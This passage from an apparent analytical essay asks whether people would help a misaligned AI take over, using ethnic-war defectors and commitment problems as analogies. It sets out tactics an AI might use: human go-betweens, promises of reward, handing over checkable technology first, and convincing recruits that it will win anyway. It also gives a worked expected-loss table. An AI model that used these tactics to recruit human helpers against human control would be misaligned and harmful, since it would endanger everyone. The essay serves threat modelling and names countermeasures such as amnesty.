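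Afghans trusted an officer more when he belonged to their own ethnic group, an advantage that an AI recruiter would lack. An AI might overcome this by using human go-betweens, as Moscow used Kadyrov. It might not need them, since people cooperated readily with GPT-5.2 when they could chat with it before a game. But they were playing for small sums and could see what it did after every move, whereas a recruit might have to wait years to learn whether an AI had kept its promises.

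Shared humanity would probably do more than shared ethnicity to stop people from helping an AI that openly intended to kill everyone, because very few people would expect to gain from helping it. It would probably do less than shared ethnicity if the AI worked through a human government or asked for small secret favours, because the helpers might not feel that they were siding against other humans. The first judgement follows mainly from self-interest, and the second mainly from the analogy with ethnic wars.

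### Why would anyone believe the AI's promise?

Suppose an AI promises someone safety and wealth after it wins. Once it has won, it will no longer need him, and he won't be able to make it keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise isn't believable if the person who makes it will later have no reason to keep it, even if a binding promise would leave both sides better off.

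Ethnic defectors have had this problem with governments, and many have suffered for it. When France left Algeria in 1962, it disarmed most of the harkis and left them behind. Other Algerians killed thousands of them, or tens of thousands by some estimates. India abandoned the Tamil National Army, and Myanmar's army did not give most of its Rohingya conscripts the citizenship cards it had promised them.

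The Spanish record in Mexico is more mixed. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their native allies and broke treaties to take control of the whole region. But a commenter on his talk noted that Tlaxcala received favoured status and better treatment after the conquest. The Spanish did not speak the local languages at first, so they left many local rulers in place and governed through them, which gave them a practical reason to keep some of their promises.

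Other victors have had similar reasons to keep their promises. A government that betrays one group of defectors will find it harder to recruit the next, and the men it betrayed can cause trouble if they still have their weapons and commanders. Moscow has kept paying the Kadyrovtsy partly because it needs someone to control Chechnya. An AI might have such reasons as long as it needed people to run power stations or fight its enemies. Shulman discusses a point at which it would no longer need them because its automated facilities could rebuild an industrial economy on their own. The helper would then lose his bargaining power, so he would have most reason to fear betrayal when the AI had become too strong to punish.

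An AI might keep its promise anyway. Shulman says that a victorious AI would have such enormous resources that it could easily treat its helpers well, and that its promises "might even be true". But having the resources doesn't guarantee that it would, and a human deciding whether to help would find it very hard to check the AI's intentions. Patel compares this to the position of segregationist politicians who knew Lyndon Johnson personally and were good judges of people. Johnson convinced them for decades that he was on their side, then did the opposite of what they wanted as president.

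An AI could deliver its side of a bargain first. Shulman expects an AI to offer technology whose benefits a government could check at once. A government that received a working weapon or medicine wouldn't have to trust a promise about the distant future. It would still be taking a risk, because the technology might contain hidden flaws and the AI would grow stronger from what it got in return.

A helper may not need to trust the AI very much. In this invented example, a man loses 100 points if the AI wins and doesn't spare him. If he helps and the AI loses, he expects to lose 15 points to punishment. He thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI would keep a promise to spare him. In the first row of the table, he is one of many possible helpers, so the AI has a 40 percent chance of winning whether or not he helps. In the second row, the AI needs him specifically, and his help raises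 its chance of winning from 10 percent to 40 percent.

| His position | Expected loss if he refuses | Expected loss if he helps |
|---|---|---|
| One of many | 40% × 100 = 40 | 40% × 50% × 100 + 60% × 15 = 29 |
| Needed in particular | 10% × 100 = 10 | 40% × 50% × 100 + 60% × 15 = 29 |

If he is one of many, he does better by helping, even though he thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the AI will keep its word. He would help if he thought the chance was above 22.5 percent. If the AI needs him in particular, as in the second row, he would have to be more than 97.5 percent sure that it would keep its word. So the danger of dying with everyone else deters him only as far as he thinks his own choice affects whether the AI wins.

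An AI would therefore want each helper to believe that the AI would win anyway. Shulman's argument that another country will take the deal has this effect, and Karnofsky's AIs also tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge. Wars provide good evidence that such beliefs matter, since many Kikuyu became loyalists only when the British seemed to be winning. To prevent defections, people would have to persuade potential helpers that the AI can still lose and that refusing to help it could decide the outcome.

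Humans also face a commitment problem when they bargain with AIs. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an essay written to provoke disagreement, proposes that people make a credible promise to reward AIs that cooperate with them when those AIs could have helped a takeover. According to the essay, people could probably check easily afterward which AIs had cooperated. A misaligned AI would have to decide whether to believe the promise, and humans have often broken their promises to allies. If some AIs accepted, human defectors might fight beside one AI while another informed on them.

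People could offer the AI's human helpers an amnesty like the one that won back many of Baghdad's Kurdish militiamen in 1991. A helper who had begun to doubt the AI's promises would have a reason to consider it. If he instead expected a life sentence, he would have little to lose by continuing to help the AI.
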